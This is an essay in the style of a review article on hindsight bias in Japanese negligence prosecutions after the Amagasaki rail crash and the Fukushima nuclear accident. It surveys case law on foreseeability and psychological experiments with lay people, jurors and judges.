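# Hindsight bias and the judgment of past risk in prosecutions after technological disasters

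## What a court must decide after a disaster, and how hindsight interferes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. It matters in criminal trials for negligence because guilt depends on what the accused could have foreseen, and such a trial takes place only if the harm has happened. After a train crash or a nuclear accident, the judges, prosecutors, witnesses and public all know the outcome before the trial begins.

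Under the legal rule, called the ex ante standard, a court judges conduct by what the person knew, or could have known, when he or she acted. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, an experimental study of American negligence law, describe the task as judging, after an event, how probable it was beforehand. The court must therefore disregard its knowledge that the precautions failed. Japanese lawyers use an ordinary word for failing to do this, *atojie*, roughly "after-wisdom". The lawyer 嵯峨 (2025), writing in *医療事故に対する過失犯の成否* about doctors prosecuted when treatment goes wrong, objects that blame by after-wisdom contradicts the concept of negligence, which presupposes that the harm was foreseeable at the time of the act.

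### Two disasters and their prosecutors

On 25 April 2005, a West Japan Railway Company (JR West) train derailed on a curve in Amagasaki, Hyogo Prefecture, killing 106 passengers and the driver (The Japan Times, 2017).

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020, *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*). The criminal case concerned only 44 people, hospital patients and nursing-home residents who died as a result of the evacuation.

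Public prosecutors declined to charge three former JR West presidents and three former TEPCO executives, but panels of eleven citizens twice voted to indict them. Kitagawa (2014) explains in *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution* that two such votes make prosecution compulsory under a 2009 reform. Courts therefore appointed lawyers, called designated attorneys, to prosecute the six men.

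Both prosecutions ended in acquittal, but the way they came to court limits what the acquittals show about whether judges can disregard a known outcome. Johnson and colleagues describe Japanese prosecutors as bringing a case only when conviction is almost certain, and the prosecutors, who also knew the outcome, had already judged these cases too weak. An acquittal after an ordinary indictment would be stronger evidence. The citizens on the panels knew the outcome too but voted for a trial, so knowledge of the disaster cannot by itself explain why the two groups disagreed.

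### What the prosecution has to prove

The charge in both cases was professional negligence, which under Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code means causing death or injury by failing to take the care one's work requires. To convict, a court must find that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that the accused could have anticipated it. The court must also find that the accused breached a duty to avoid the harm by not taking a specific precaution that was required, and that this omission caused the deaths.

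The criminal law professor 前田 (2017), in *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*, points out that a court cannot convict the head of a railway simply for failing to prevent accidents in some way. The prosecution must name the specific act the defendant failed to take. In the case against the JR West presidents, that act was an instruction to fit an automatic train stop, a device that brakes a speeding train, to the one curve where the train derailed.

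The chain of causation can be long. In the TEPCO charge, as the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) summarised it in its final decision, seawater entered the turbine buildings, the plant lost power, the reactor cores overheated and hydrogen exploded. The explosions forced an evacuation, during which 43 people died after long journeys and waits, and one more patient died because the hospital's doctors had to leave. A precaution is relevant to causation only if it would have broken this chain in time, which a sea wall still under construction on 11 March 2011 would not have done.

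Hindsight is appropriate for this last element, because a court deciding what caused the deaths should use everything that investigators have learned since. But the court must ignore much of that material when it decides what the accused could foresee, even though the same expert often testifies on both questions. Hindsight can also affect how the court judges the duty to avoid the result, because an accident makes the missing precaution conspicuous. In the TEPCO case, the designated attorneys proposed making the buildings watertight, and the appeal court dismissed the idea as an afterthought. Tanii (2024), in *Questions Raised by the Case of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power*, thinks that dismissal should be reconsidered.

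Foreseeability and duty also depend on each other, because a duty to take a more drastic precaution requires firmer grounds for expecting harm. Tanii gives the example of a driver who thinks "I might cause a traffic accident". She must drive carefully, but she does not have to leave the car at home. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that operations can go wrong does not have to give up surgery.

### Concrete foreseeability and mere unease

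Anyone who runs a railway or a reactor can imagine that something will go wrong one day. If that were enough for guilt, the requirement of foreseeability would protect almost no defendants. One school of Japanese criminal law came close to this position. Its unease theory (*kigukan-setsu*), which the criminal lawyer Hideo Fujiki developed, requires only that an ordinary person would have felt uneasy about the possibility of that kind of harm, not that the concrete course of events was foreseeable.

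The theory grew out of a poisoning in 1955. A factory of the Morinaga dairy company added an industrial stabiliser to its powdered milk. After nine sound deliveries, the supplier sent a reprocessed waste product containing arsenic under the usual name, and the factory used it without testing it. At least 49 infants died. 史 (2025) recounts in *危惧感説の再検討* that a district court in Tokushima first acquitted the factory's managers because nobody could have foreseen the substitution. After an appeal and a retrial, the same court convicted the production manager in 1973 and sentenced him to three years. It reasoned that people in the food trade felt uneasy about adding a chemical without a guaranteed grade to food, and that this unease justified a modest precaution, such as ordering a guaranteed grade or testing what arrived.

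Fujiki defended the theory on grounds of fairness. He argued that people who venture into the unknown know that they cannot tell what may happen, and that if they bear no responsibility, the victims are left to bear the consequences. Critics replied that almost everything in modern life causes some unease, so the theory has no natural limit.

In 1976 the Sapporo High Court sided with the critics, in a judgment that the Courts of Japan publish in full. A nurse had swapped two cables of an electric scalpel before an operation on a two-year-old. Because the team was also using a heart monitor, the mistake created a new circuit through the child's leg, causing a burn that led to amputation below the knee. The court held that a general, abstract unease is not enough. The accused must have been able to foresee the specific result that the offence requires, here bodily injury, and the basic part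 of the causal chain leading to it. The test is what an ordinary person in the same position could have foreseen, in this case an ordinary theatre nurse.

The court still upheld her conviction. It found that she knew the cables could fit the wrong sockets. She testified that she did not know where the current went, but the court held that after about five years of assisting at operations she could have recognised that the device passed it through the patient's body. She could therefore have foreseen that a wrong connection might cause an electrical injury, and the court did not require her to have foreseen a burn or understood the circuit through the heart monitor. Her lawyers had pointed out that even a specialist, asked after the accident, denied that swapped cables could cause such a burn. The judges answered that difficulty in finding the cause afterwards does not prove that an ordinary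 person could not have foreseen the harm beforehand. Hindsight can sometimes make an accident seem less foreseeable, because its unusual mechanism draws attention away from the simple danger.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2000 about a fire in a railway tunnel at Ikoma. A contractor had left out an earthing plate when joining a power cable, and stray current slowly burned a conducting path through the connector. The court found that the contractor could foresee a fire even though he could not foresee how that path would form, according to the court's summary, reproduced by the lawyer 中山 (2023) in *鉄道トンネル内における電力ケーブルの接続工事を施工した業者につきトンネル内での火災発生の予見可能性が認められた事例*.

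Japanese case law requires concrete foreseeability of the result, although the details of the mechanism may remain unknown. This requirement does not settle how narrowly to describe the danger. On every railway a train may derail somewhere, but it takes evidence to claim that one may derail on a particular curve. After a disaster, the only description that comes readily to mind is the one that matches what happened, so hindsight can influence the judgment even under this stricter test.

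Some of Fujiki's ideas remain in use. The Tokushima court matched the burden of the precaution to the degree of foreseeability, and 前田 describes present law in much the same way: the foreseeability must be strong enough to support the particular duty, given how grave the harm would be and how easily the accused could avoid it. The Tokushima judges added that the burden should increase where the possible harm is exceptionally serious, as in train accidents. 史 reads the JR West and TEPCO decisions as keeping the duty in proportion to what was foreseeable, without this increase. The scholar Furukawa objects that the method can lead a court to choose the precaution first and then ask how much foreseeability would suit it, when the foreseeable danger ought to determine the precaution.

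If a court looks only at what the executives knew, a company does better at trial the less it investigates. 前田 finds considerable force in this complaint. The ex ante standard meets part of it by including what the accused could have known. Some scholars would build on Fujiki and hold that a person must make inquiries when circumstances ought to cause unease, and that the harm counts as foreseeable if those inquiries would have revealed a concrete danger. Without that last condition, a court could convict someone whose inquiries would have found nothing, merely because the time spent on them might have averted the accident by luck.

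### Hindsight bias and outcome bias in one example

Suppose the manager of a chemical depot beside a river puts off building a flood wall for a year. Forty people, the foresight group, read the file as it stood on the day of his decision and estimate the chance that a flood will reach the tanks within the year. Their average estimate is 5%. Another forty, the hindsight group, read the same file but learn from one added sentence that a flood did reach the tanks. Their average estimate of the chance as it stood on the day of the decision is 20%.

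Experiments on hindsight bias usually measure it as the difference between two such averages:

hindsight bias = mean judged probability with outcome knowledge − mean judged probability without it

In the example, this gives 20% − 5%, or 15 percentage points. A negative figure would mean the flood looked less foreseeable after it happened than before, an effect called reversed hindsight bias.

Suppose instead that both groups answer 5%, but the foresight group gives the manager's decision seven marks out of ten and the hindsight group gives it four. The hindsight group sees the same risk but thinks worse of the decision because it turned out badly, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it with students who judged medical decisions and gambles and who understood that they had all the relevant information available to the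 decision-maker.

Bernstein et al. (2016) list outcome bias among the many other names for hindsight bias, though they note that some authors distinguish the two. The distinction matters in court. Better evidence of how the risk looked at the time may correct an inflated probability, but it will not help a manager whose judges accept the 5% figure and condemn him anyway. Nobody can tell from a bare verdict of "negligent" which of the two errors the judges made, or whether they made one at all.

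The subtraction compares two groups, so it does not identify any biased person. It also does not establish that 5% was the right answer, since the foresight group may have been complacent. The higher figure is partly reasonable, because a flood is evidence about the river and a sensible engineer would raise her estimate for next year. The mistake is using that evidence to judge the risk as it appeared on the day of the manager's decision. If he could have obtained a flood survey by asking for one, both groups should read it, because the ex ante standard covers what he could have known.

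Hindsight bias seems to arise partly from how people ordinarily look for causes. A study quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes how people explaining an event concentrate on the earlier facts that point towards it and give little weight to those that pointed elsewhere. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that launched the experimental work, found that knowing an outcome changed which facts readers considered relevant and how probable they judged the outcome. In a trial, this can distort how people weigh the evidence before anyone estimates a probability. For example, everybody may focus on one engineer's warning that the executives originally saw among a hundred reassuring documents.

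Nobody can measure hindsight bias in an actual judgment, because that would require comparing it with the judgment of a second bench that did not know about the disaster. No court could find such judges for an accident like Fukushima. Evidence of the bias's size has to come from experiments in which some participants learn the outcome and others do not.

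## Experiments with lay people: how much does knowing the outcome change judged foreseeability?

Fischhoff ran the first such experiments with university students in Israel. The students read a passage of about 150 words on an event that few of them knew, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, in this case victory for either side or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One randomly chosen group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, Fischhoff added a final sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one. Three of the endings were false, so he could separate the effect of believing an outcome from any tendency of the facts to point towards what really happened.

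Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while students who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff repeated the comparison with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students judged an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. About 70% of the informed students gave estimates above the uninformed group's average, so a few extreme answers do not explain the increase. Only about 2% thought the reported outcome had been certain.

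The outcome students believed in sometimes made a large difference to how relevant they judged a fact. For example, the passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students had. In a further experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. A court attempts something similar when it asks what an executive could have foreseen. Students who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for the reported outcome than students who had not. Neither figure differs reliably from the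 original 10.8. Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how much an outcome has changed their view, though he allowed that some might notice the change and be unable to reverse it.

Fischhoff and Beyth found the same pattern in people's memories of their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. This is a reason to trust a memo written before a disaster more than its author's later testimony, because an engineer who sincerely remembers being worried may be wrong about how worried he was.

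### From a judged probability to a finding of negligence

A court rarely assigns a probability to what the accused could have foreseen. It decides whether he was negligent, and knowing the outcome may shift judged probability without changing that decision. Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether the decision changes, using 76 Stanford undergraduates who listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, in which actors played six witnesses.

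The case concerned a drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or a loose boat jammed under it in winter, the river could flood, and an operator on duty could prevent this by raising the bridge. The foresight group heard a planning committee discuss whether to employ an operator. The hindsight group heard a trial in which a bakery was suing the city for flood damage. The city had decided against an operator, and in the bridge's first winter a barge had lodged under it and the river had flooded. Both groups had to apply the same rule, which required an operator only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%, because an operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage.

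Six of the 25 people in the foresight group (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 people who heard the trial, 29 (57%) held the city responsible for not hiring the operator. About half of those 51 also heard the judge warn them about hindsight, but the warning made no detectable difference.

Probability estimates differed much less between foresight and hindsight than verdicts did. Weighting Kamin and Rachlinski's reported averages by the number of people on each side gives roughly 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This four-point difference accompanied more than twice the rate of adverse decisions because the evidence already put the risk close to the 10% threshold. A meteorologist had testified that the river reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years, and a retired dock inspector remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in forty. If the evidence had suggested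 a 1% chance, a shift of the same size would probably have changed few verdicts. Hindsight bias is therefore most dangerous to defendants whose cases were already close on what was known before the accident.

It is also possible that the students chose a verdict first and a number afterwards. The average estimate was 18% among hindsight students who decided against the city and 16% among foresight students who decided in favour of the operator. Among the rest it was about 7% in both groups. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that they cannot rule this out. If so, some of what looks like hindsight bias may be outcome bias expressed as a percentage. They also gave the hindsight group no instruction on the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the effect. In a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to remove reasonable doubt, a finely balanced case should end in acquittal.

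Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested members of the public eligible for jury service instead of students. Participants watched a videotape about a railroad that had been ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous section of track. One third judged, before any accident, whether the railroad should comply. The others learned that an accident had followed and judged whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages, an extra sum by which American courts punish conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. Hastie and colleagues describe the differences between foresight and hindsight as dramatic on almost every measure. Hindsight had a slightly smaller effect on liability judgments among participants asked to act as jurors than among those asked for a personal opinion, so the role may make people a little more cautious.

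The two groups answered different questions, so the size of the difference between them is hard to interpret. Punitive damages require more than a mistaken decision to keep running trains, so the mismatch probably made an effect harder to find. The implications for the legal system are disputed. Hastie and the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued from related experiments that juries are poor at setting such damages, but Lempert rejects their policy case in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

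*Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (LaBine and LaBine, 1996) used a design that better isolates the effect of a bad outcome. In the study, 297 community residents read descriptions of therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. Under a 1976 California ruling, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. In one version of each story the patient became violent, in another he did not, and a third gave no outcome. People who read that the patient became violent rated the violence as more foreseeable than either of the other groups did, so the difference cannot be entirely due to the peaceful ending making violence seem less foreseeable. They also rated the therapist's actions as less reasonable and were more likely to find negligence.

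Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes a real case that LaBine and LaBine thought hindsight might have influenced. A psychiatric patient in Michigan shot his mother dead when she tried to stop him firing a gun in his aunt's house. The court held that she was a foreseeable victim. The only evidence of a threat to her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier, recording that her son "keeps threatening his mother for money".

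These experiments leave it unclear whether a worse disaster produces a larger bias. Hastie and colleagues varied the damage from $240,000 to $24 million and found no effect on any measure. But most of the studies that Peters reviews found that people assign more fault when the injury is more severe. In one, anaesthesiologists judged the same care as appropriate 31% less often when they believed the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. The results may differ because people react differently to lost money and lasting injury. None of these studies involved harm close to the scale of a train crash with 107 deaths.

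### How much of the blame comes from judged probability

People may blame an unlucky decision-maker because the harm looks more probable in hindsight, or simply because it happened. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, tried to measure both effects in ten experiments with a total of 2,043 Americans recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans and exclusion rules before collecting the data.

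In Kneer and Skoczeń's main story, Ms Russel grows strawberries and houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She usually pays for flood protection, but this year she spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In the neutral version, the river stays low. In the bad version, an unexpected downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children drown. Participants rated the objective chance of a flood, Ms Russel's negligence, and the blame and punishment she deserved. They also rated whether she had good reasons to believe there would be no flood, which the researchers treat as a measure of how probable a flood was from her point of view.

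The table gives the difference between the bad and neutral versions as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two group averages by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Judgment | One ending only | Both endings side by side | Chance estimated before the ending | Alternative ending also described | Expert puts the chance at 5% |
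|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66* | 0.03 | 0.57* | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Probability from her viewpoint | 0.78* | 0.22* | 0.49* | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Negligence | 0.61* | 0.26* | 0.46* | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70* | 0.49* | 0.56* | 0.48* | 0.38* |
| Punishment | 1.18* | 0.63* | 0.83* | 0.44* | 0.63* |

These figures compare people told of a flood with people told of no flood, so they combine any rise in judged probability after a bad outcome with any fall after a good one. They are therefore likely to be larger than the effect of hindsight bias alone.

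Kneer and Skoczeń first used a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect passes through others. In the flood story, the ending changed how people saw the risk from Ms Russel's point of view, which in turn changed how negligent they thought she was and how much they blamed her. Once these steps were accounted for, the ending had no significant direct effect on blame. But about two thirds of its effect on punishment was direct, and about three quarters in a second story, in which a man tests his repaired car by speeding through an intersection.

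However, a mediation analysis cannot establish which judgment came first. The participants gave all their answers after learning the ending, and someone who already blamed Ms Russel might have raised their probability estimate to match, as the Stanford students may have done. The experiment with an expert is a stronger test because it changes the probability directly. Participants read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. If the ending affected blame only through probability, this should have removed the ending's effect on blame. The effect fell from 0.70 to 0.38 in the flood story, and only from 0.52 to 0.40 in the driving story.

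On those figures, hindsight bias accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the effect on blame, and outcome bias for much of the rest. The share due to hindsight could be somewhat higher, because the expert did not completely equalise people's views of Ms Russel's reasons. But these results are hard to reconcile with the near-total mediation in the first analysis.

When participants saw the lucky and the unlucky farmer side by side, about 80% gave them the same probability, allowing a five-point margin because the on-screen slider was imprecise. Most people therefore seem to agree, on reflection, that the flood happening does not change how likely it was. This supports calling the shift an error by the participants' own standards. But only about half treated the two farmers alike when judging punishment. Outcome also matters in Japanese criminal law, where the same carelessness is not professional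 negligence if no one is killed or injured.

Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome had little effect. Describing another way the story could have ended did more, reducing the outcome's effect on punishment from 1.22 in that experiment's control groups to 0.44. The expert's figure was most effective at reducing the effect on judged probability. But nobody in the story disputed that figure, and Kneer and Skoczeń warn that the choice of expert is critical when an expert's opinion has so much influence. When experts disagree about whether a danger was 5% or close to zero, the court has to choose between them after the disaster, and hindsight can affect that choice too.

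### The size of the effect across studies

The legal experiments found relatively large effects. LaBine and LaBine compare their result with a 1991 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, which found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.35. An effect that small can still change decisions near a threshold. According to LaBine and LaBine's account of the meta-analysis, at most 18 to 27% of observers may change their decision, for instance from "not negligent" to "negligent", when they know that an event occurred and the task is unfamiliar to them. The minimum was zero.

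Recent attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated the experiment in which participants try to answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average d of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. Their combined effect across all comparisons was only 0.12.

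FORRT's register of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The second failure, by Pinto in 2024, is so similar to the Brazilian study in subject and wording that both may describe the same sample. The Brazilian result, though labelled "failed", fits a weak effect better than no effect, because the confidence interval that Seda and colleagues report, 0.07 to 0.37, excludes zero.

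The disagreement is about the size of the effect, and nobody has explained it. Fischhoff's vignettes describe remote events in which readers have no stake, and their effect may vary with the population or the translation. The studies of negligence use different stories and methods and mostly find an effect in the same direction, so the evidence for hindsight bias does not depend on his experiment alone. But these results do not justify a standard correction, such as a judge subtracting 10.8 percentage points from every estimate, because that figure is the average of a few student samples from the 1970s.

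### Why knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Fischhoff thought that as soon as people hear of an outcome, they combine it with everything else they know about the event to form a coherent story. This would explain why they do not notice the change and cannot undo it when asked, since they no longer have a separate memory of their earlier view. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on his original paper, he still describes the bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's perception of the world.

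He also considered that people might reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the points at which events could have gone another way. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which avoids the wrong turnings. An accident investigation similarly starts with the derailed train and traces each cause to an earlier one, so its account contains few of the alternatives that managers faced at the time. He also suggested that people start from a probability of 100%, because the event did happen, and adjust downwards too little.

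More recent work treats the bias as a by-product of learning. Groß and colleagues found in 2023 that people misremembered their own earlier estimates even when they had learned the true values only of other objects in the same domain. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of that work, describes the bias as appearing together with better estimates for new objects. If this is right, learning that helps an engineer predict the next flood also makes it harder for her to remember how the last one looked in advance. A judge who learns a lot about tsunamis during a trial would face the same difficulty.

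### Very surprising events and reversed hindsight bias

Hindsight bias might reverse when a catastrophe had seemed almost impossible, unlike a river flood, which everybody can imagine. People might then say afterwards that nobody could have expected it. Mazursky and Ofir reported such a reversal in "I could never have expected it to happen" (1990). Mark and Mellor disputed it in 1994, and the argument continued into 1997, according to the references in *Hindsight Bias Around the World*.

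The best-known field evidence comes from the nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. For *Individual differences in reverse Hindsight bias*, Verplanken and Pieters (1988) asked 212 people two months before the accident how likely it was that nuclear power would cause many casualties in the Netherlands. Five months after the accident, they asked the same people for similar estimates in hindsight. They reported a reversed hindsight bias, in which people looking back judged the danger to be smaller than they had at the time. Verplanken and Pieters also expected the effect to depend on need for cognition, which is how motivated someone is to think things through.

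This study improves on vignettes by recording what people believed before a real disaster. But it could not include a comparison group that remained ignorant of Chernobyl. The accident happened in the Soviet Union, and the mass casualties in the Netherlands that Verplanken and Pieters had asked about did not occur. Fischhoff and Beyth had found that people remember giving lower probabilities than they actually did to things that did not happen. Some of the apparent reversal may therefore be ordinary hindsight bias about the absence of a Dutch disaster.

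Motive is also a plausible explanation for reversal. People who might share responsibility for a disaster, or who supported the technology, have a reason to believe that it was unforeseeable. If so, the direction of the bias could depend on who is judging. A company's engineers might remember the danger as smaller than it seemed to them at the time, while evacuated residents might remember it as obvious.

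Hindsight bias may also depend on how well people can explain the event. Some psychologists hold that it occurs only if people find a causal explanation. On this view, a surprise makes people look for a cause, and the outcome begins to seem predictable if they find one but stays surprising if they don't. Reversal would then be more likely in the first days after an accident than at the end of a trial, when investigators have explained the accident in detail.

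An experiment on Fukushima fits this explanation. In *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures*, 446 people in Germany, Singapore, the United States, Vietnam, Japan and Sweden read one of two versions of the Wikipedia article on the plant, written from either a foresight or a hindsight perspective. They then judged how likely, inevitable and foreseeable the disaster had been. Reading the hindsight version increased hindsight bias. Participants in both groups probably already knew about the disaster, so the difference shows the effect of a written account more than of the news itself. Official accident reports, which every judge in such a case must read, are also written with hindsight.

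There is too little evidence of reversal to suggest that judges will generally underestimate the foreseeability of rare disasters, but there is enough to rule out assuming that hindsight always works against the defendant.

### Long trials and very rare events

In Japan, these experiments are most relevant to the citizens' panels, because their members are lay people. The resemblance is still loose, since panel members deliberated together and nearly all the experimental participants answered alone. Peters adds that trials have higher stakes, fuller facts, decision-makers who are accountable, and defence counsel who can challenge a story that relies on hindsight. He thinks these features together could weaken the bias considerably, although no single one is likely to remove it.

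Hindsight could also have a stronger effect in a real prosecution than in these experiments. Kamin and Rachlinski's participants heard 30 minutes of evidence that was almost identical in the foresight and hindsight conditions. In a real prosecution, the disaster determines which evidence investigators collect. They search the company's files for warnings about the accident that occurred and have no reason to collect warnings about accidents that did not. Even a completely detached judge therefore reads a file that was selected in hindsight. Vignettes cannot measure this effect, because the experimenter gives every participant the same file.

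The problem is worse for events as rare as those that nuclear engineers consider. If a tsunami exceeds a given height once in ten thousand years on average, the chance of such a wave in any one year (the annual exceedance probability) is 0.01%. Few people can express such a number on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who answers "1%" because it seems the lowest reasonable figure overstates the probability a hundredfold, with or without hindsight.

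The existing results also cannot be extrapolated to such rare events. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome added about 11 percentage points to its judged probability, which was also roughly a doubling of the odds. For an event with a 30% chance, the two calculations give similar results, 41% and 46%. For an event with a chance of 1 in 10,000, adding 11 points gives about 11%, while doubling the odds gives about 1 in 5,000. A judge who added 11 points would think the accused had ignored a serious danger, while one who doubled the odds would see almost the same risk as an unbiased judge. Among students who were not told what had happened, the lowest average probability for any outcome was 6.3%, more than 600 times the tsunami's yearly chance. Fischhoff did find that less likely outcomes gained proportionally more, but only within the range he tested.

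Rare events also make it harder to separate bias from proper learning. In an example from Fischhoff and Beyth, someone draws two red balls and two blue from an urn of unknown contents. If the fifth ball is blue, their estimate of the chance of drawing blue should rise a little above 50%.

With a rare event the proper revision can be far larger. Suppose that engineers disagree about the geology of a coast. They consider it 90% likely that a great wave has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and 10% likely that the chance is 1 in 100. Their combined estimate is

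0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900.

If the wave arrives the next year, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the more dangerous geology from 10% to about 92%, and the combined estimate rises to roughly 1 in 110. This eightfold increase involves no bias. To judge the engineers' earlier decisions, a court has to return to the estimate of 1 in 900, which includes the 10% probability they gave the more dangerous geology at the time. Participants in these studies never have to do this, because each vignette describes a risk they can grasp from a short file.

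The uninformed group's complacency, which Kamin and Rachlinski call a foresight bias, may also matter more for rare events. In the Nixon study, events that people had judged extremely unlikely or impossible occurred more often than they had predicted.

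## Experiments with judges, and attempts to remove the bias

Professional judges tried the JR West and TEPCO executives without a jury. Judges often have to disregard things they know, such as a confession they have excluded from evidence, so they might resist the hindsight bias that students and potential jurors show. Only a few experiments have tested this, and their results conflict.

### German judges and a case of criminal negligence

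The experiment closest to a criminal trial for negligence comes from Germany. In 2016 the psychologist Aileen Oeberst and the criminal lawyer Ingke Goeckenjan published an experiment with 84 judges. They recruited the judges at training courses and randomly assigned them to read a case with or without its outcome. The judges then rated how foreseeable the harm had been and decided whether the defendant was negligent. Palo Alto University provides a summary of the study with long extracts.

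Judges who knew about the harm considered it significantly more foreseeable and found negligence more often. In a mediation analysis, the difference in perceived foreseeability accounted for the difference in negligence findings. This analysis cannot prove that the judges decided on foreseeability before negligence, but judges at least learn to reason in that order, because foreseeability is a condition of criminal negligence in Germany, as it is in Japan.

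These judges were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience. A presiding judge with decades of experience might answer differently.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked the judges how foreseeable it had been that some unspecified harm would occur. Knowing the outcome did not significantly change their answers. The researchers suspect that the two groups understood the question differently, since the judges who knew the outcome would have thought of the actual harm while the others had to guess. If the result is real, hindsight distorts judgments about whether a particular accident was foreseeable more than judgments about whether any accident was. A Japanese court cannot simply switch to the broader question, though, because a general sense that something might go wrong is not enough for guilt.

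### Lawyers and judges assessing a bankrupt company

In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability* (2020), Niek Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues at Leiden and Utrecht tested a much larger group. The participants were professionals who investigate company directors after a bankruptcy, and more than half were lawyers. They read a one-page case about a new chief executive who tries to save a failing company with a risky plan. One group read no ending, while the other read that the company went bankrupt, its employees lost their jobs and several suppliers failed with it.

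The first experiment analyzed responses from 633 professionals. Those who did not know the outcome put the chance of bankruptcy at 48%, while those who knew of the bankruptcy put it at 52%, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. This effect was small (d = 0.20). Knowing of the bankruptcy had a much larger effect on opinions of the plan. The average rating worsened from 4.8 to 6.2 on an 11-point scale where 11 is the worst score, which works out to a d of about 0.66.

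A rise of four percentage points can hardly explain why the plan was judged so much more harshly, so most of the change is probably outcome bias. The instruction to ignore the bankruptcy may also have reduced hindsight bias in the probability estimates, since it came with the probability question. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because every participant who was told of the bankruptcy received the instruction.

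In the second experiment, 836 other professionals divided 100% among three possible endings: a rescue, a bankruptcy and continued uncertainty. Those who had read of the bankruptcy gave it 42%, compared with 34% among those who had read no ending. The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.49), and Strohmaier and colleagues think the new way of asking may explain why it was larger than in the first experiment.

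In the first experiment, participants who knew the outcome rated the chief executive's legal responsibility higher than those who did not. In the second, both groups averaged 3.3 out of 7. The uninformed group had read the same account of the consequences as the informed group, and had to assume the company went bankrupt when answering. Both groups therefore judged him with a bankruptcy in mind, so the comparison is a poor test of hindsight bias.

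Strohmaier and colleagues also tested whether a desire to punish contributes to the bias. They measured how strongly each participant believed in free will, which earlier research had linked to that desire. In the second experiment, knowing of the bankruptcy raised its estimated probability by about 12 points among firm believers and 3.5 among the more doubtful. When the company was saved and there was nobody to blame, belief in free will made no difference to the bias. This belief is only an indirect measure of the desire to punish, but the pattern suggests that some people judge a harm more foreseeable because they want to hold somebody responsible. That desire is likely to be stronger after a hundred deaths than after a bankruptcy.

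Only 49 of the 727 participants in the first experiment and 24 of the 1,002 in the second were judges, so the results mainly concern insolvency practitioners. *Making sense of business failure* (Strohmaier, 2020) describes an experiment by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde that did use judges. The judges read about a mayor whose new road harmed the environment as a side effect. They were more inclined to say that he had harmed it intentionally if the local animals would die than if the road would only disturb them temporarily.

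### Why rulings on police searches did not shift

The law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have run some of the best-known experiments on American judges, including those behind Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2002), *Judging by Heuristic*. In a 2001 article, they concluded that judges showed hindsight bias "to the same extent as mock jurors and other laypersons". Conklin (2022) quotes this finding in a review of the evidence in *I Knew It All Along*, and also cites a 1993 study in which judges who assessed the work of auditors showed the bias.

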